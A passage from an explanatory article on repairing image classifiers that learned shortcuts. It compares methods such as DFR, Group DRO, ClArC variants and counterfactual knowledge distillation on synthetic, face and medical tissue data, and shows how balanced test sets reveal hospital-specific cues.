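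Two of the rival methods use no explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small balanced set, and Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it classifies worst. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the direction in the network's internal features that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network to be less sensitive to it.

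The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The two tissue columns differ in whether the hospital was strongly correlated with both classes or only one.

| Method | Average of all nine | Tissue, both classes | Tissue, one class | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
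| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, but its lead came mostly from the squares and faces. On the three medical versions it averaged 79.3%, barely ahead of RR-ClArC's 78.7%. On one of them it brought no improvement, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

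The methods also received different help. The other four methods had labels showing which images contained the shortcut. CFKD didn't need these labels, but its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, which the other methods couldn't use. DFR normally uses separate data for its balanced set, but here it had to reuse training images, in most cases only 32. Bender helped to develop CFKD and SCE. The results are good evidence that counterfactual images can help to repair a classifier when a reliable teacher is available, but weaker evidence that they are the best way to do it.

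Delzer and Bender also tried to find the shortcuts without the labels. They used SpRAy, which groups importance maps by similarity so that a person can inspect each group and recognise a strategy. It worked almost perfectly for background brightness in the squares, but gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions. It grouped one set of tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class.

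Maps that looked clear to a person were not always the most useful. Easily readable maps of the faces often failed to separate the groups, while less readable maps of the squares separated them well. Maps seemed to be useful when they were similar within a group and different between groups. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced even their successful results, because these took extensive tuning.

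### From a suspicion to a proof

An unreliable explanation can still be useful if someone checks what it suggests. Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on markers specific to each hospital's X-rays. If a map or an edited scan draws attention to such a marker, an engineer can test whether the classifier relies on it, and a false lead wastes only the time spent on the test.

The test should use ordinary images in which the suspected cue and the class are not correlated. One of the tissue classifiers was 99.0% accurate on validation images in which hospital and diagnosis were correlated as in the training data. It was 55.3% accurate on test images with equal numbers from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, and 9.2% accurate on the worst combination. This drop showed, without an importance map or generative model, that the classifier relied on something that differed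 between the hospitals, although someone first had to think of separating the images by hospital.

The balanced test doesn't show what that something was. The two hospitals' images differ visibly in colour, but they may also differ in less obvious ways. Editing a slide's colour could narrow down the cause, provided the edit doesn't also change the tissue. If the decision changes, colour alone is enough to affect it. If it doesn't, the engineer has to look for another difference between the hospitals.
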